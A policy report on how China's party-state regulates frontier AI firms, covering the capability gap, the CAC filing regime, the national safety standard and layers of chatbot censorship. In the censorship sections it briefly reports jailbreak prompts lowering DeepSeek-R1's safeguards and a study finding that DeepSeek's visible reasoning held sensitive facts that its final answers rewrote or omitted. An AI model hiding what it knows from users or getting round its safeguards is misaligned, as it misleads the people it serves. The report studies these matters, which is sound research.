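# Chinese Party-State Control over AI Firms: Does It Slow or Speed Frontier AI?

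## China's AI firms, the bodies that govern them, and what restraint requires

Chinese companies build the most capable AI models outside the United States. They work under a party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) that can keep a product from the public, fine a company and stop its researchers from travelling. The party-state also wants these companies to catch up with their American rivals and the country to stop depending on foreign technology, above all American chips. Its control over AI firms could therefore slow or speed up the development of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

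Whether Party-State control slows or speeds frontier AI matters because of catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from the misuse of AI, for example in weapons or cyberattacks, or from loss of human control over it. Finding and correcting a dangerous fault in a model takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind has a reason not to take that time. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), an essay on a deliberate slowdown among American companies, treats whether adversaries could catch up while the Americans made room for safety work as a key question. That worry would shrink if Beijing could and would hold its own firms back, but if it is pushing them to close the gap, everyone has less time to find and correct dangerous faults.

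### The developers

Eight companies lead Chinese work on large general-purpose models. Four are established internet groups: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent (Hunyuan), Baidu (Ernie) and ByteDance (Doubao), which also runs the video app Douyin. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, while ByteDance belongs to its founders, staff and private investors.

The other four are younger. DeepSeek has ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up with Alibaba among its investors. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax, the last of the eight.

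None of these firms is a state-owned enterprise in the way that China's big banks are, but the state invests in the sector. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. The committees want American companies to have a home-grown alternative, so they are not neutral. Still, private ownership clearly does not make these firms independent of the government.

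The firms also differ in whether they publish their models' weights, the learned parameters that let anyone download, run and alter a model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish theirs. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but not Qwen 3 Max (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Commercial motives explain much of this. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024 and switched to publishing weights after seeing the fame DeepSeek gained from its open R1 model. A Zhipu product director also said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's paid service unless the model behind it was open.

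### How far they trail

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The most detailed comparison comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two. The American model closest to V4 Pro in estimated ability was GPT-5, then about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models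 only two months old.

The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a published mathematics contest, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to published tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. The eight-month figure therefore deserves more weight, even though an American government body produced it.

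Claims of a much narrower gap tend to rest on percentages. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance had fallen from 15 percent earlier in the year to about 3 percent. But two models can differ by only a few points on a test when both score near the maximum, and a percentage gap does not convert into months. The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, who put the lag at two to three months.

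The founders of the leading firms are gloomier. In *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, Li (2026) reported in July that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek put the lag at six to 18 months and blamed a shortage of computing power, not talent. Cheung and Wang cite Liang's remarks to investors in May, when he put the lag at up to two years. They also cite Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie, who said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all. Founders who want more chips and capital have some reason to stress how far behind they are, so these estimates are not neutral either.

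In cyber capabilities, where misuse is an immediate worry, the lag looks a little shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The House committees argue that nobody should now count on a safe six-month lead. They cite an American developer's September 2026 report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. These estimates are close to one another, and the committees mainly dispute whether a lead of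 that size offers any protection.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one in its own laboratory. The gap can also change. Chinese firms have made some of their progress through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and some by renting American chips in overseas data centres. Both have become harder to do. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule of November 19 on overseas computing could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing.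 The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's researchers put their own lag at three to six months and thought it could reach nine months without distillation.

This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer object to measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They separate what Chinese firms can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they derive from American models and hardware, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A firm that learns from a leader's models has less to learn when the leader pauses. It is harder to say how fast that firm could progress alone, which depends partly on what Beijing does.

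### Who governs them

Several bodies regulate AI in China, each with its own mandate, and there is no general AI law. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers.

The party leadership sets the direction. It wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal set in a 2017 national plan, and wants the party to keep control of the technology. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Xi Jinping has also told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top policy-making body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

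The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that AI companies deal with most. It began by managing internet content, and its first concern is still keeping what people read and watch within the party's limits. It wrote or led most of China's AI rules and runs the filing system that AI services offered to the public must pass through. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turns those rules into technical requirements. Many of its standards are not legally binding, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with the rules.

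Other ministries focus mainly on growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, supports AI infrastructure and has pushed for assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in manufacturing and telecommunications, although it also helped issue the ethics review rules that took effect in March 2026. The science ministry handles research policy, and the commerce ministry handles trade. In 2026, the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

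Below them, provinces and cities compete for talent and investment. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the arrangement with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

Disagreements among these bodies have changed policy. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected publicly, and companies including Baidu lobbied privately. The final version, issued in July 2023 as the Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the public, was milder. The NDRC was its second signatory, a sign of the planners' growing influence.

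Government bodies also disagree about open weights. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the NDRC has helped draw up plans to share AI with developing countries. Meanwhile, the commerce ministry has been discussing what should stay in China. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a compromise that would let basic models be released freely and set tighter rules for stronger ones. In August 2026, this was still a proposal from legal scholars and state media and had not become law.

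### "Development and security"

Officials routinely pair these aims as "development and security". Cheung and Wang describe the party's idea of security as closely tied to development and national sovereignty, so more of one aim does not necessarily mean less of the other. On this view, a country that depends on foreign technology is insecure however carefully it uses that technology. Their example is a Chinese ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model. Its data leaves the country, it cannot inspect the system, and the owner can cut off access at any time.

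On this view, falling behind is itself a security risk. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a phrase common in party circles in the title of an analysis of the 2023 rules: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 pairs development with security, requiring the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision.

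The party has also used the reverse formula. Cheung and Wang cite Howard Wang's "Security Is a Prerequisite for Development", a paper on the party's priorities. Officials can use the same vocabulary to defend a delay or a subsidy, so it is not possible to predict from the slogan which one a company will get. But under the slogan, anyone in the system who proposes slowing AI down for safety's sake has to explain why the delay will not leave China weaker.

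### Brakes, accelerators and the conditions of restraint

A brake is any control that delays the training, internal use or release of a more capable model, or adds a check before any of these steps. An accelerator is any policy or pressure that leads firms to build or release more capable models sooner. Neither term implies anything about safety. A political test that delayed a chatbot by two months would be a brake even if nobody used that time to look for dangerous faults. American measures should be treated separately, because the delay they caused to GLM-5.5 slowed a Chinese firm but is not evidence that Beijing can or will restrain one.

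A control can reach a model at five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What a control at this stage can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The firm builds the model from data and computing power | The existence of the model |
| Internal use | The firm uses the model itself, for instance for research, without offering it to the public | Accidents inside the firm, and use of the model to build its successor |
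| Public service | Customers use the model through an app or a paid connection | Misuse by customers; the firm can still change or withdraw the model |
| Open-weight release | The firm publishes the weights | Copying and alteration beyond anyone's control |
| Transfer abroad | Models, technology or skilled staff leave China | Use and further development by foreigners |

The stages can follow one another quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and uploaded the full weights on July 27, so it had 11 days in which it could still have withdrawn the model. Publishing weights on an international website also transfers them abroad, so the last two stages often happen at once. How much danger this adds is disputed. The House committees warn that a user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung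 and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run such models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has it, already owns stronger ones. That argument addresses China's national security but not the risk from a criminal who needs only one working exploit.

At any of these stages, a government that wants to stop a firm must meet four conditions:

- **Legal authority.** It needs the power to order the firm to stop.
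- **Knowledge.** It has to know what the firm is doing, which is hardest during training and internal use, when outsiders see nothing.
- **Capacity.** It must be able to judge whether a model is dangerous and to enforce its decision. The testing of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives some idea of the difficulty: the developer's chosen tests and CAISI's put the same model six months apart.
- **Willingness.** It has to accept the cost of acting, including the chance that a rival pulls ahead.

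If a government fails to meet any one of the four requirements, the firm can carry on, and a government may meet all four at one stage but not at another. The Interim Measures, for example, cover services for the Chinese public but exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so the CAC can use them to hold back a chatbot but not to halt a training run.

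## Filing and registration before public release

A Chinese company must file a chatbot with the CAC before releasing it to the public. The Chinese term for this filing is *beian*, which normally means submitting documents to an authority for its records. For large generative models, it has come to mean that officials also test the model before release and that the company needs a filing number to offer the service lawfully.

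### From news feeds to chatbots

The system began as a way to control news feeds. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes it to the party's alarm over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose what each reader saw, because the party could no longer decide which stories reached the public first. The CAC drafted rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. The rules do not use the term "artificial intelligence". They require platforms to promote approved content, bar unreasonable price discrimination, and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

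These rules also created the algorithm registry, the CAC's record of filed algorithms. Article 24 required a provider to submit its name, the type and use of its algorithm and a self-assessment report within ten working days of starting the service, so on paper it could file after launch.

A second set of rules, which took effect in January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Technology companies had steered regulators towards this term because "deepfakes" sounded more sinister. The rules extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", firms that supply the technology behind other companies' services. One model can therefore appear in the registry twice. Baidu filed Ernie as a service provider for its app and website, and as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses.

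The Interim Measures followed in August 2023, after the CAC had softened its April draft. Article 17 requires providers of generative AI to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. In practice, the CAC also added a second, much harder procedure that the text does not describe. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, bases its account of this procedure on Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. During the summer of 2023, regulators relied on a 2018 security check for new internet technologies, which also involved the police. They then replaced that check with a separate filing for large models, which the CAC runs alone. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers said.

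### Who has to file

All three sets of rules require filing for services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from internet control and refers to a service's power to sway public opinion or bring people together to act, but none of the rules defines it. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the CAC applies the phrase to every AI service the public can reach, including chatbots, image generators and paid APIs that let outside developers use a model.

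The filing requirement also covers foreign products. Apple had completed a filing to bring its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a November story linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators sometimes apply the requirement to products meant only for business customers.

Companies must file when they offer a model to the public, regardless of how capable it is. A company has to file for a modest public chatbot that writes poems, but not for a much stronger model that it uses only internally. The rules also set no threshold for training compute, which foreign laws often use to identify frontier models.

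Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model only have to register the app with the local CAC office, which does not repeat the full review. Most of the burden therefore falls on companies that offer their own models.

### One chatbot, two tracks

A start-up that has trained a language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot begins with the algorithm filing, which is entirely online. The company uploads its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. It describes the algorithm's data sources, architecture and logic. It also explains where users will encounter the algorithm in the product, how many people use the product each month and how the product protects minors.

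The main document is a security self-assessment, and the CAC supplies seven templates for different types of algorithm. The template for a public generative AI service covers risk mitigation, users' rights, content handling, and the security of the model and its data. The one for a ranking algorithm includes questions about the diversity of what it shows. Officials mostly check that the submission is complete, and the lawyers described this track as largely a formality. A shopping site filing its recommendation algorithm would be finished at this point.

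The chatbot goes on to the large-model filing, which runs through the CAC's office in the company's province. The start-up has to add several documents:

- the service agreement that users will accept;
- the rules it gives to annotators, the people who label its training data;
- a list of keywords that it blocks;
- the questions it used to test the model.

The company also creates accounts that let officials test the model before its public release. If officials dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers said the CAC had passed this testing to outside agencies, which they did not name. The CAC has not published its test questions, but every insider Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other forbidden content to be the main concern.

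Accounts of the procedure conflict. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that companies start the large-model filing themselves, while others said that companies wait for the CAC to ask. Some provincial offices seem to run their own tests, while others may only forward the documents to Beijing. Those interviews date from the spring of 2024, but two years later Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations, which leaves the CAC a lot of discretion. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass changes its model and tries again. A company that keeps reapplying this way never receives a formal refusal that it could challenge.

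Once the central CAC completes the filing, the chatbot receives a number and can open to the public. The company must display the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page. The CAC announces completed filings in batches. The algorithm registry lists little more than each algorithm's name, category, purpose and owner, in Word files that cannot be searched as a single database. The regulator does not publish the technical submissions.

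The company's duties continue after release. It has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed, and twenty to cancel the filing if it closes the service. Lawyers also described continuing contact between the CAC and AI companies, much like the CAC's dealings with social media platforms.

### What the national standard requires

The fullest public account of what a model must achieve is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for large-model filings in practice. Several leading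 developers that have to meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of the state, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
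| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. For the main test, assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions and have people judge the answers. They run a second test of the same size using keyword filters or automatic text classifiers. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

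Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. When tested on at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that touches on politics. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

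A test with 1,000 questions is large enough to be informative. Near the 90% pass mark, chance would shift the score by about two percentage points either way, so a model that gave forbidden answers to a fifth of the questions would almost certainly fail. But the company writes the questions and can train the model on similar material, a risk that led CAISI to rely partly on unpublished tests when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. The CAC's own questioning through test accounts may reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

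A 90% pass mark also suits some dangers better than others. A regulator can tolerate a chatbot that gives a politically unwelcome answer to one in ten awkward questions, and ask for improvements, but one good answer may be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The list of 31 risks does not name cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism and content that other laws prohibit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the current rules mainly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risk, but it sees the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators would be willing to set limits on dangerous capabilities as well.

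The standard also covers training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, a company samples it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean, and run an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean. Companies must also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve it to users. In its introduction, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter clauses while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

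### What the filing system leaves out

Of the five stages at which a control can reach a model, the filing system has a firm hold on only one.

| Stage | Effect of the filing system |
|---|---|
| Training | Data checks and records for models meant for public service; no permission needed to train |
| Internal use | None |
| Public service | Testing and approval before launch |
| Open-weight release | No clear check on publishing the weights |
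| Transfer abroad | No check on a service offered only to foreigners; separate export rules apply |

The filing requirement is least clear for open-weight models. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, "etc." Uploading weights involves neither kind of interface, although the "etc." could be read to cover it. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open source among the main features of Chinese AI regulation. A company that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot still has to file the chatbot, but people around the world may already have copied the model by the time the CAC approves the chatbot.

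The exemption for research and internal use matters more for frontier development. Because the Interim Measures cover only services for the public in China, a company can train a model of any size and use it to write code, design experiments or prepare data for its successor without telling the CAC. The exemption makes sense because universities and laboratories build many models that the public will never use. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 large models in May 2024, including 60 developed by academic institutions. Requiring research models to pass a political content test would have slowed research without protecting anybody.

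But the exemption applies equally to a student's experiment and the strongest system in the country. The CAC may not learn what a frontier model can do until the company asks to release it, months after staff began working with it. An accident during training, the theft of the weights or a model's misbehaviour inside the company could all happen before then. Until the company asks, the CAC has no authority under the filing rules to stop it and no regular way of knowing what it is doing.

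New versions of a filed model may also escape a full review. Under the standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment "in-house" after an important upgrade, and under the filing rules, they should report changes. Neither clearly requires government testers to examine the new version before users get it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists only one filed service that changed its details in two months, when more than 1,100 were on file. Chinese companies upgrade their models far more often than that. Either they file major upgrades as new services or they don't report most upgrades to the regulator. If they don't report most upgrades, filing would check a company's entry to the market but only weakly check each more capable model after that.

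### A licence or a registration?

Two well-known foreign-based scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether the process is closer to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, cites lawyers' reports that many firms are "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

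Zhang and Sheehan disagree about whether the government just keeps a list of models and otherwise leaves companies alone, or decides which models the public may use. If Sheehan is right, the government could also use that power to block a model that is dangerous for non-political reasons.

The legal text supports Angela Zhang's description. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to rules under which a company files after its service has started, and it does not mention permission. Her description also fits the algorithm filing and the registration of apps built on an approved model. The evidence on the large-model filing supports Sheehan. Officials get access before launch, can repeatedly demand changes and issue the number a company needs to launch. Pi and colleagues, who studied the registration manuals and later rules, call the system "pre-market approval" and say that deploying a service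 without a number is illegal.

For a company launching a chatbot on its own new model, filing is effectively a licence. Its informality helps the regulator in some ways, since the CAC can tighten or relax the process without changing a law. Pi and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly added duties to the same system, which began with news feeds and now also covers labels on AI-generated content and chatbots that imitate a human companion. The government could add a test for dangerous capabilities in the same way. For now, the licence depends mainly on what a chatbot tells the public, so it gives little information about what a skilled user could do with the model.

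### How many models have passed

Reported totals differ widely depending on which of the two tracks they count. The algorithm registry is much larger. By November 2025 it held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. Services that offer generative AI to users made up 67% of the entries, and technical support for such services another 20%. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

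DeepSeek had two entries in the registry, the first from June 2024, seven months before the company became famous worldwide. The number of entries reflects how many separate products a company runs, and large internet groups run dozens, so it is almost useless as a measure of technical strength. Anyone using the registry to follow frontier AI would have had little reason to pick out DeepSeek.

Large-model filings are far fewer. The CAC completed 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more for 2025, which brought the total to 748. By October 31, 2026, the CAC had completed 1,245 filings in total, along with 955 registrations of apps that use a filed model. It completed 497 of the filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

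The pace also rose during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 new filings for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 for March and April. September and October had 133, more than two a day, so the filing system is not keeping the number of Chinese AI services down.

Officials may not be able to examine so many submissions properly. Pi and colleagues doubt that regulators can check all the technical documents in full. This is a reasonable suspicion but not a finding, because they studied the system's design and could not observe how regulators verify the documents. Bit Wise has more direct evidence from a lawyer, who said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full review for high-risk models only. The CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for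 data exports that spring, partly because of a similar backlog. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and cut its cost to companies. The number of filings almost doubled the next year. A larger staff, better tools or lighter checks could each explain some of that increase.

### How long approval takes

There is little public evidence on delay. The only official average comes from Beijing, where city officials told a press conference in February 2026 that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported this figure and the city's total of 216 filed models.

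Beijing wants to attract AI companies, so it has good reason to present its office as fast. Its staff also have more practice than any other city's, so a start-up elsewhere may wait longer. An average of completed filings also leaves out companies still revising their models, and the CAC does not publish their number. In May 2024, 36kr found that only about 45% of the models it had counted were registered. Regulators had not necessarily rejected the rest, since many of their developers may never have applied.

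A two-month filing delay does little to stop a well-funded company from building a more capable model, because its engineers can train the next model while officials review the current one. The delay would be serious if development had to stop, since Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months and would lose a third of that time. During the wait, a company can also sell to businesses, where the hurdles are lower, or open the service abroad first. Bit Wise expected some companies to do each of these. The company still loses two months of Chinese users and revenue, which hurts a start-up more than it hurts Tencent and could slow later training if money is short.

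### Penalties

If a company releases a service without filing, regulators can fine it or order it to take the service down, and in extreme cases the responsible individuals face criminal charges. App stores also help enforce the rules. Pi and colleagues report that some have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for an algorithm registration number before listing a new one. This is an effective way to police consumer products, because an app missing from the main stores has trouble finding users.

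In November 2025 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, reported that regulators had punished a group of apps for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The campaigns grew in 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports in its July issue that the first phase of a CAC clean-up dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. By the end of June, the CAC and its local offices had filed or registered fewer than 1,600 services and apps in total. Most of the 14,000 products had therefore probably never been filed or registered, which suggests that small services can quite easily reach the public without filing.

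The CAC has sanctioned large companies too. According to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the apps sanctioned that year included ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI, again for poor labelling. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also cites labelling, together with new sector-specific rules, as the main reason for the stricter enforcement.

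These cases show that the CAC is willing to act against a leading developer's products, but not that it would hold back a frontier model despite the commercial and national prestige attached to it. Correcting a label is a small burden for ByteDance and does not affect its research. The CAC is not publicly known to have kept a leading model off the market because of its capabilities.

### Rewards for filing

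Some local governments pay companies to complete the process. Shenzhen offers up to RMB 1 million, roughly $140,000, for each registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues see such payments as industrial policy that encourages compliance and draws AI companies to the city.

Officials elsewhere treat filings as an achievement. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total at the time. The individual guidance that shortened Beijing's filing time is part of the same effort. The CAC's provincial offices review models for a national regulator while working alongside local governments that want as many approvals as possible. Helping companies meet the requirements need not lower them, and may well produce better filters and cleaner documents. Still, officials whose city advertises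 its approvals have a reason not to prolong a doubtful case.

The subsidy can offset the cost of preparing test questions and documents, and may cover all of it for a small company, but it is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Because Shenzhen pays per algorithm, the subsidy also favours a company with many modest products over one that concentrates on a single strong model. DeepSeek, with its two entries, would have gained little.

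## Political content rules and what compliance costs

A company must make a chatbot politically acceptable before releasing it to the Chinese public. Developers work on this at several stages, from collecting training data to checking answers already on the user's screen. Audits have found extensive censorship in the chatbots' answers. There is much less evidence that censorship makes the models worse at coding, mathematics or science.

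### From training data to the chat window

The state has already censored the text that developers collect from the Chinese internet. But to compete globally, developers also need foreign sources such as Wikipedia, which cover taboo subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Wall Street Journal). *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper on an early Chinese language model, describes a simple way to clean such data. The developers collected 9,759 sensitive words and divided them into two lists. A word on the "black" list removed the whole article, while a word on the "blue" list removed only its paragraph. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar keyword library, used alongside a blacklist of pornographic, violent and fraudulent websites.

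Waight (2026) found that state-coordinated media in the training data can shift a model's answers even when the Chinese state does not regulate the model's developer. Some pro-Beijing slant therefore comes from the data, without any effort to comply with content rules.

The company then trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers, which can teach it to refuse a question, change the subject or give the official position. This does not necessarily remove the underlying information from the model. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes a study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model rewrote or omitted them in the answer.

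The last layer is a set of filters around the model. DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with 11 rules, and the service can then retract the answer. The filter serves both political control and ordinary safety. One rule requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and another forbids advice on making weapons or hacking.

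Other companies cut the conversation off more abruptly. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes tells the user to change the subject and then erases the exchange. A 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said operators had to suspend service to anyone who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

The CAC also checks these measures after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it had the Chinese developer Baichuan stop using questionable data sources, and 360 improved its detection of political and pornographic content.

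### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the company trained into the model, but not the filters on the company's servers. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25% of 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics without the filter, and to 9% with it. When testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the figures were 86% and 4%. The filter lowered the rate partly by being very strict, as the service refused 87% of the jailbreak requests.

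How much political censorship remains in a downloaded model varies by company. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights when researchers ran the model themselves. The researchers also gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 prompts on censored subjects and counted only 13 clear refusals, most of them about Tiananmen. Woo reported that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers.

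A model that refuses few questions is not necessarily politically neutral, because it can answer with the official position instead. In the CEIAS test, a later Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5, gave answers dominated by Beijing's views to 86% of questions about other countries' Taiwan policies.

DeepSeek advises developers who run R1 themselves to add a similar filter and lets them choose its rules. A foreign company can drop the rule on Chinese policy and keep the one on weapons, but a criminal can drop both. The content rules therefore have much less effect on an open-weight release than on a hosted service, including on non-political content.

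### What recent audits found

In the peer-reviewed 2026 audit *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

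The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness in the Chinese models cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM's openness fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, because the version tested predated the Interim Measures. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness, and three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023.

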